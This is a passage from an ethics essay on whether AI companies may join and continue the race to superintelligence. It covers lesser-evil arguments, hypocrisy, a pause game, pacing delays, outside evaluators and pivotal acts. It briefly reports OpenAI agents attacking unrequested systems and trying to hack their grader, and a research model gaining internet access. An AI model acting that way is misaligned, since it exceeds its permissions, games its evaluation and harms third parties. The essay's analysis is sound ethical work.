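| 75% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 10% | 2 |

A careful company therefore has a reason to lead, because the more likely it is to win, the more it can speed up the race without raising the overall risk. But a strong leader frightens its rivals more than a weak one does, so the actual multiplier probably rises too. The newcomer may also underestimate its own risk. If that risk is 16%, not 10%, the break-even multiplier at even odds falls to 1.11.

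A race to the top would help by making the rival safer. If the rival copied the newcomer's methods and cut its own risk from 20% to 16%, the average risk would fall to 13%. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 19.5%, slightly lower than if the newcomer had stayed out.

However, this calculation sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. If the rival's risk were 70% and the newcomer's were 60%, it would still favour entering, as long as competition added little. Amodei evidently doesn't accept this, given his assurance that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible. His position requires the risk to be small, as well as smaller than a rival's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

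### How much does competition add?

Nobody has measured the multiplier for AI companies. The best-known theoretical work, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to skimp on safety to finish sooner. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. So a newcomer does more harm in a field where teams win by skimping on safety.

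*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between countries would leave less time to solve alignment and make it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together.

There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up more than 300 people for a game in which each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

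The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers explored the results further, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind.

This suggests that a newcomer who pulls ahead could make its rivals less careful. But players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe, which is roughly what Amodei hopes will happen among companies. The winners, however, tended to have made more unsafe choices than the losers.

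The game's results don't give a value for the multiplier. Every race had two players, so they don't show what happens when a third joins. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, and people might play differently if it could kill everyone. The multiplier is probably above 1, but no one can say confidently whether it is above or below 4/3.

### Would the others slow down?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 after helping to found the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that one company's withdrawal would change little. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he said that too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He therefore rejected the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that they all slow down but each one races because it can't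 trust the rest. He agreed that if they were, joining the race would be wrong, much as littering is wrong.

If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these developers would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to be at the frontier. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. The world would also lose the work a safety-minded company can do at the frontier, such as inventing precautions cheap enough for its competitors to adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering evidence about what the most powerful models can do.

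Carlsmith gave similar reasons. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he warned that you also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He wasn't certain that the company's overall effect was good, and he didn't think that question settled whether he should work there, since someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He supported a global halt to building superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely, and thought a wiser world wouldn't allow Anthropic or any of its rivals to try. But he didn't think this meant Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors intended to press ahead whatever anyone else did.

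Karnofsky's picture of the other companies may be out of date. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Welcoming a proposal doesn't commit anyone to it, so this doesn't prove that either would slow down. But a company that excuses itself by saying its rivals would never agree has a duty to ask them, and to make an offer they could accept.

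Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being and acknowledged that they might bias him. These stakes don't refute their arguments, but the arguments depend on guesses about how much safer Anthropic is and how its rivals would behave, and a large stake in the answer makes it easier to guess wrong.

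### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The excuse is much older than AI. In a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could say the same. Most people would give that defence very little weight, but he found it hard to refute if you judge actions by their consequences.

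Glover didn't think it worked to reply by asking what would happen if everybody did the same, because the answer depends on how you describe what the scientist is doing. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if scientists took these jobs only when someone equally qualified would otherwise have taken them, the world would be much as it is now. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can also lead to disastrous advice. For example, a country might disarm alone because the world would be better if every country disarmed.

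Glover relied mostly on side effects. The scientist could do something useful with his time instead. By accepting the job, he makes such work look more respectable to colleagues who admire him. If he refuses on principle, he might slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he could campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also described spirals, in which one person's choice influences the next person's, and so on.

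All of these apply to AI companies. A developer full of people famous for worrying about AI makes the work look respectable to others who worry about it. The spiral is visible too, as each new company can become the dangerous rival that justifies the next one. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology alone, and several of its leading researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they hoped would be more careful.

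A developer might answer that it speeds up the race by only a few weeks, which hardly matters. Glover's best-known example addresses this kind of excuse. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has now noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's paper, explains his conclusion that we should count each small contribution as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero. If ten developers each bring superintelligence forward by three weeks, the people working on safety lose about seven months.

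### Clean hands

Some people would refuse the chemical weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover quotes the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who held that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. An engineer might likewise say that she won't build a machine that could kill everyone, even if someone else will.

Glover admired people like this but thought they could be too concerned with their own purity, because others may suffer as a result. He discussed a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover replied that if the visitor refuses in order to preserve his integrity, nineteen people die who would have been freed.

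The case for taking part is in one way stronger for an AI company than for the visitor, who has to kill somebody. If the newcomer in the example really reduces the risk from 20% to 15%, every living person is safer, and it is hard to see who could object. But people can reasonably doubt the company's numbers, because the newcomer is guessing both its own risk and the multiplier, while the visitor can count the captives.

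Another difference between the cases counts against the company, which doesn't take anyone's place when it enters the race. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so a scientist who takes it keeps out anyone worse, and the sober driver replaces the drunk one. The AI company is more like a driver who loads a second lorry with explosives and sets off down the same road, hoping to arrive first.

Even someone who is right to take part remains responsible for what they do. If the sober driver hits a wall and the lorry explodes, he owes the survivors help, an honest account of what happened, and some effort to keep explosives off that road in future, even if the other man would probably have done worse. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he isn't sure whether it is ever moral to build superintelligence because you could do it more safely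 than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary.

### Not everyone can be the safest

Every developer can use the lesser-evil argument, but if five companies each claim to be the safest, at least four of them are wrong. The mistaken companies may still be sincere, because people tend to overrate their own judgment and a company mostly hires people who already think well of it.

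A developer could correctly reply that it needn't be the safest, only safer than whoever would otherwise win. But the excuse gets weaker with each company that uses it. Suppose a third company with a risk of 14% joins the two in the example, and each has an equal chance of being first. If the added competition doesn't make anyone hurry, the average risk falls from 15% to about 14.7%. If it raises every company's risk by more than about 2% in relative terms, the third company does more harm than good, even though it is safer than the original rival.

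### Can the public trust the careful company?

The argument also requires a company to stay careful when this becomes expensive. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, thinks the argument makes this harder (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). If you believe the world is safer when your company is ahead, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable.

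You could defend some of this as a sensible response to change, since a company that stays behind has less influence once several others are ahead. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's reason is good or just convenient. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as the most capable model available. Some employees have said that holding back was a priority at the time and never a promise.

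Anthropic's main formal safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no shares in the company who can choose most of its directors. Critics object that Anthropic hasn't published all its agreements with investors, so the public can't know whether those directors have the power to dismiss the chief executive. They also point out that some former employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company, which Anthropic addressed only after a critic made this public in July 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary, and that November more than a thousand people signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company".

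Anthropic kept its two limits on military use when the government threatened to punish it, and Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. This is evidence that Anthropic can resist pressure. But giving up a customer is easier than dropping out of the race to build transformative AI, and Carlsmith himself was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

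### When the excuse would hold, and when it would lapse

A company that relies on the lesser-evil argument should be able to show that others would build the same kind of system about as soon without it. It should also show that it poses less risk than they do, by enough to outweigh the competition it adds. It can't be the only judge of that, so outside experts with full access need to compare its practices with its rivals' and publish what they find. Few rivals would grant that access voluntarily, so the company has a strong reason to support laws that require it.

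The developer also has to show that it couldn't do the same good less dangerously. If it can develop safety techniques on models slightly behind the best, or persuade others without being in the lead, it has no excuse for leading. The argument also doesn't justify everything a company does while it is in the race. A company might be justified in training a powerful model because it needs to study one, but that need wouldn't justify releasing the model a month early to increase the quarter's revenue.

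The excuse would no longer apply if the dangerous rivals stopped, or offered to slow down on terms the company could verify. It would also no longer apply if a safer developer took the lead, because the company would then be the more dangerous of the two. OpenAI accepted a similar condition in its 2018 charter, when it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

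Evidence about the company's own models matters too. Karnofsky said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments to act or other companies to stop. So the company has to keep asking what withdrawing would accomplish, since an accident or an election could change the answer.

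People can easily stay in a race after their reason for joining is gone. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb first, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

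## Must developers accept the constraints they ask of others?

A developer can stay in the AI race while asking everyone in it to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, and their critics ask why they don't slow down first.

Imagine a skipper who tells a harbour meeting that everyone should stop catching cod for a year because the stock is about to collapse, then goes out and catches cod the next morning. Her neighbours could say that she should stop now, even if the other 49 boats carry on, or that she should stop once the others do. Or they could ask only that she support a law that would fine her along with everybody else.

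A developer makes a unilateral commitment when it accepts a limit regardless of what its rivals do, and a conditional commitment when it accepts the limit only if they accept it too. A developer can support a law without making either commitment.

Which of these we can fairly demand depends on how much the limit achieves if only one party keeps it. If the skipper stops fishing for cod, she saves about a fiftieth of the catch, and less if the other boats take the fish she leaves. But if she tells the meeting that nobody should dump engine oil in the harbour, she has to stop dumping hers today, since every litre she keeps out of the water helps. Publishing test results, protecting whistleblowers and guarding a model against thieves are like keeping oil out of the harbour. They protect people even if no other company does them, so a developer that asks others to do them can't wait for its rivals.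 A pause in training is more like giving up fishing, because rivals who carry on can undo most of the delay it was meant to create.

A developer that won't support a binding law is much harder to excuse than one that won't constrain itself until its competitors do, because the law would bind them all. A developer that calls for such a law and then lobbies for an exemption tailored to companies like itself has no defence.

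### What hypocrisy costs a speaker

Many people think a hypocrite has no right to criticise. *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, 2018) gives the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat in the entrance exam for American law schools. Jeff reproaches Kate, who points out that he cheated too. Kate still deserves blame, but Jeff lacks the standing, or right, to blame her.

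For Fritz and Miller, a hypocrite is someone who has broken a rule and is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not himself, with no good reason for the difference. Breaking the rule isn't enough. If Jeff is ashamed of cheating and blames himself as much as he blames Kate, the charge of hypocrisy loses its force. Nina, who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time, may still blame other liars.

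Fritz and Miller summarise the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's 2010 explanation of why hypocrites lose the right to blame others. Wallace argued that everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism, and that a hypocrite protects his own interest while ignoring other people's, and so treats them as less than his equals. Fritz and Miller agree about equality but point out that someone can blame others hypocritically in private, where it hurts nobody. In their version, people have the right to blame each other because they are moral equals. The hypocrite exempts himself from blame, which amounts to denying that equality, so he gives up the basis of his own right. They compare him to a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance.

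The philosopher Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrites always lose the right to blame. Petty and arrogant people also blame others badly, and nobody thinks they lose that right. We can also learn from a bad person's criticism. In a second paper, *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (2019), Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person may still apply the rule to himself, whereas a hypocrite doesn't. And criticism can be useful even when the critic has no right to make it.

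Amodei holds his own company to one of the standards he sets for others. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His position would be weaker if he said that his rivals were reckless to race while Anthropic was right to. He would then need a good reason for the difference, and Anthropic's belief that it is careful would not be enough, because every company believes that about itself.

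Losing the standing to blame doesn't make someone's advice wrong. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan 2022) discusses a chief medical officer who told people to stay at home during the pandemic and then travelled to her second home. Her trip didn't change how the virus spread, so her advice was as good as before. O'Brien and Whelan think accusations of hypocrisy tend to distract people from whether the policy is right. They say the hypocrisy shows, at most, that the advice is hard to follow.

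A company that says AI could kill everyone but keeps building it may not believe its own warning. Or it may believe the warning and think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. You can't tell which just from its continuing to build.

### The pause game

A simple game shows when a company that wants a pause would still choose to race. Two companies each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives your company's payoff on an invented scale where higher is better, and your rival faces the same choice.

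| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth less than pausing together because the winner would also have to live with a more dangerous AI. If *p* is the probability that your rival pauses, then on average pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

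If each company thinks the other is 60% likely to pause, racing is worth 2.6 and pausing only 2.4. They both race and get 2. Both would prefer to pause together and get 4, so neither is lying when it says it wants a pause. If their confidence rises to 70%, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so they both pause.

Pausing is harder to justify when more companies are involved. If a company has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is about 66%. If one rival that keeps racing is enough to spoil the pause, the case for racing is slightly stronger than the case for pausing.

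Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Racing is the better choice even if you are certain that your rival will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both companies still end up with 2 each when they could have had 4 each by pausing.

A conditional commitment works well when racing alone has a payoff of 3. Each company promises to pause if its rival does, and once both have paused, neither gains by breaking the promise. They only need a way to check that the other has paused. When racing alone has a payoff of 5, the same promise achieves very little, because each company would gain by breaking it as soon as its rival paused, so only enforcement helps. A fine that lowers a racing company's payoff by 1.5 would make pausing the better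 choice if its rival is at least 50% likely to pause, and a fine of more than 2 would make pausing better whatever the rival does. A company in this position can sincerely campaign for the fine while it continues to race.

Even a unilateral pause can work when the payoff from racing alone is 3. If your rival can see that you have paused and believes that you won't start again, it does better to pause too. When the payoff from racing alone is 5, your rival will race instead.

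A promise to stop only after every other laboratory in the world has stopped places no real constraint on a company. A company that says it will stop when others do should therefore say which others, what evidence would satisfy it, and how soon it would act.

The payoffs measure only what the companies want, and a duty can require a company to accept a loss. But how much the company must give up depends on how much its pause would protect other people.

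### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was among its backers, according to Dawn. He founded xAI the same year, and it launched its chatbot, Grok, that November. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, also signed, and his company released new language models in April.

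Despite the appearance of hypocrisy, neither company broke the rule in the letter, because these models were all weaker than GPT-4. The letter also called for a pause by all the main developers, imposed by governments if the companies wouldn't agree. Signatories hadn't promised to stop building alone, but they did owe support for a law that would bind them too. In 2024 Musk backed a Californian safety bill that would have applied to xAI, but the governor vetoed it.

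The stronger complaint about Musk is that he made a joint pause harder by starting another company that would have to agree to it. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. But xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

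Amodei thinks the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Changing your mind because the facts have changed isn't hypocrisy. But six months in 2023 could have been used for work other than experiments, such as finding ways to check that a company had paused. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field down and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

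### Anthropic stops promising to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment not to release a model that could do catastrophic harm, and to pause if its safety measures fell behind. The Center for AI Safety, which opposed the change, reports that Anthropic mainly argued that other companies wouldn't stop, so if it alone kept to strict limits, it would fall behind them and do little to reduce the overall risk.

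This argument is sound if racing alone is worth 5. If it is worth 3, Anthropic gave up something valuable, because a rival that could count on Anthropic to pause had a good reason to pause as well. The Center for AI Safety describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and the faster race becomes a reason to weaken commitments further. According to Axios, the safety index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause near specified danger thresholds. Some of the reviewers have long worried about advanced AI, but anyone can check this finding against the companies' published policies.

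The policy that replaced Anthropic's promise still requires it to delay a dangerous model if it has a lead over its rivals, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or until it loses the lead. This also makes sense in the game, because a company that is well ahead loses less by pausing alone. If pausing alone has a payoff of 2 instead of 0, and racing alone has a payoff of 3, pausing is worth 2*p* + 2, which is never less than the *p* + 2 from racing. So the leader has the weakest case for saying it would lose too much by pausing first.

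A company that openly drops a promise is more honest than one that officially keeps it but ignores it in practice. The company still lets down the people who relied on the promise, and it makes its later promises harder to believe.

### What the pacing essays promise

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies should pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because the incident with OpenAI's agents worried him. He thought a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

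Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two were conditional, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would therefore need the government's support.

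In November he proposed a law and announced further steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for it. These steps mostly match parts of the proposed law, but on a smaller scale.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei asks the law to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them access similar to an employee's | Require this of every frontier company |
| Using a new model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | Impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
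| Training | Delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks | Block models that pass capability thresholds without better safety and security |
| Release | Paused general release of new frontier models | Let the government block releases that put the public at unacceptable risk |
| Stopping all development | Would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely | Not proposed |

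According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

Anthropic's training delay, from November to January, is a real unilateral step. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

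Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to defend, because Amodei thinks the right period is at least 60 days. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage while its rivals don't wait at all, so it could reasonably promise to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google do the same, with the evaluators checking compliance. Its rivals would then know exactly what they could get by agreeing.

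### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effects of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. During those six weeks, Anthropic's staff can continue their research and improve their methods with the models they already have.

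The waiting periods would have a larger effect. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that superintelligence would come 37 days later with the 14-day wait and 126 days later with the 60-day one. All of these delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

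These estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has seen, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The small effect of the training delay is easier to believe, because a company that postpones one training run but continues its other work shouldn't expect to lose much time.

Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too weak. He had already compared developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), he likens the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver ought to stop the car. Lifland is less critical and thinks the wait is useful practice, since a company that has never kept a new model from its own researchers for two weeks probably doesn't know how to do it for three months.

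Small steps can also persuade rivals that a company is sincere, but only if the company gives something up by taking them. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company. Anthropic has shown that it will accept a delay that does it little harm, but nobody yet knows whether it would accept one that seriously hurt its business.

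### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Gibson reports that in September it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Deutscher reports that a few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with their own next flagship model.

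The pause in late September was an appropriate response to a failure inside the company, but it doesn't show that the company would slow down to let its competitors' safety work catch up. The November delay is better evidence that OpenAI might join a general slowdown. It also counts against the view that the companies are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, since both leaders accepted a delay when neither had a guarantee from the other.

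Still, OpenAI might have had its own reasons, and outsiders can't easily check what either company did with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI has usually put more weight on law than on voluntary restraint. In June, the day before Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That is a good reason to support a law, but it doesn't justify delaying precautions that work even if only one company takes them, and OpenAI's own pauses suggest that it knows this.

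### Evaluators inside the company

These promises are worth little if only the company can check them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a confession that even a long report can be incomplete.

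In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is necessary. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, nobody should publish that prompt. But a company could also call an embarrassing fact confidential, and readers wouldn't know what they had missed. A simple safeguard would be to let the evaluators say publicly how much the company removed and whether they agreed.

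Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

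These are good reasons not to rely on a voluntary scheme, but Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators, which would answer the first objection. And METR has published at least one finding that is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive has just called for everyone to slow down. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports.

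### Would the laws bind Anthropic too?

More broadly, Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to make other companies adopt practices that Anthropic already has, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals a lot. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks he clearly puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

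A company that asks for a law it already obeys may still be asking for a good law, but a better test is whether it supports rules that would burden it. In Anthropic's case the evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz thought the company's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. But in his November essay, Amodei said that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued when they fail to take reasonable care. Together with a longer waiting period than Anthropic keeps and a government power to block its models, these rules would be a serious burden on the company. Whether it lobbies for them when Congress writes a bill will matter more than the essay.

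In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February.

Amodei defended the company's position in the essay he published twelve days later. He wrote that stopping or pausing the development of AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes but thought its record supported the overall strategy.

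If he is right about the other developers, Anthropic can warn about the race and stay in it without hypocrisy. But a company can be consistent and still be unsafe. Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a grade of C+.

### Equal limits and unequal burdens

The same rule can affect a leader and a follower differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the follower's scores 60. If a law lets each company improve by 20% a year, they can reach 120 and 72 after a year, and the gap grows from 40 points to 48. If the law instead forbids anyone to go above 120 for three years, the follower can catch up. Both laws treat the companies equally, but the leader will prefer the first and the follower the second.

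Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a company whose new model matched an existing one wouldn't have to wait, so the burden would fall mostly on the leading company. At least while Anthropic leads, this counts against Karpf's claim that the proposals all benefit Anthropic.

Legislators sometimes treat companies unequally to make a law fairer. New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, puts its main burdens on companies with large revenues. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them. They might be right if, for example, their large customers require the same paperwork from every supplier.

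The biggest inequality is between countries. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep these export controls while asking China to cooperate on safety. Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports for this purpose. A Chinese official could fairly object that this plan asks China to slow down and stay behind. Amodei answers that authoritarian states shouldn't build the technology first, but he could hardly expect China to accept that argument.

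The controls do make it easier for American companies to slow down, because a lead of 6 to 12 months gives them some time to do so without falling behind. Amodei sees this as a reason to keep the controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The controls might provide enough time if addressing the danger takes only another year of work, but if it takes ten, the United States will have to offer China something that makes an agreement worth signing.

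A related dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The technique is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as standard practice.

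American companies that object to distillation can be accused of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text whose authors mostly never agreed to it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A company that learns from other people's writing but forbids others to learn from its model's writing needs a good reason for the difference. It could say that distillation lets a competitor copy its product cheaply, but novelists make the same complaint about AI. Safety is a better reason, because the copy might have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. But this applies equally when one American company distils another's model.

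The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, shows that most countries will accept an unequal rule if they get something in return. It lets five countries have nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them. In exchange, the others get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons.

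The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have thousands of warheads, and many other members complain that the five haven't kept their promise to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement that let the leading developers stay ahead would face the same complaint. To make it fair, the leaders could share medical advances and safety methods with the countries that held back. They could also accept limits on their own systems that tighten on fixed dates, and let those countries help choose the inspectors.

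## May a developer stop its rivals by force?

Some developers might refuse every limit, whatever the others offered. Suppose a company called Alder has built a superintelligence that reliably does what Alder tells it. Another company, Birch, is about to switch on its own system, which Alder's scientists think has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Birch won't wait and no government will make it, but Alder's AI could disable Birch's computers tonight.

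If a neighbour were about to strike a match in a building full of gas, you could knock it out of his hand without asking permission. Alder thinks it is in the same position.

To end the danger for good, Alder would have to stop every other careless project as well as Birch's. People who write about AI safety call this a pivotal act, meaning a single action, taken with the help of powerful AI, that ends the danger from all other AI projects. The term was originally broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which could include a peaceful invention. The moral dispute is mostly about acts that use force.

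### The case for acting

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch described an argument that he had heard from dozens of people and thought was wrong. A superintelligence could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe superintelligence eventually. So the first group should use its AI to shut the others down, by force if necessary.

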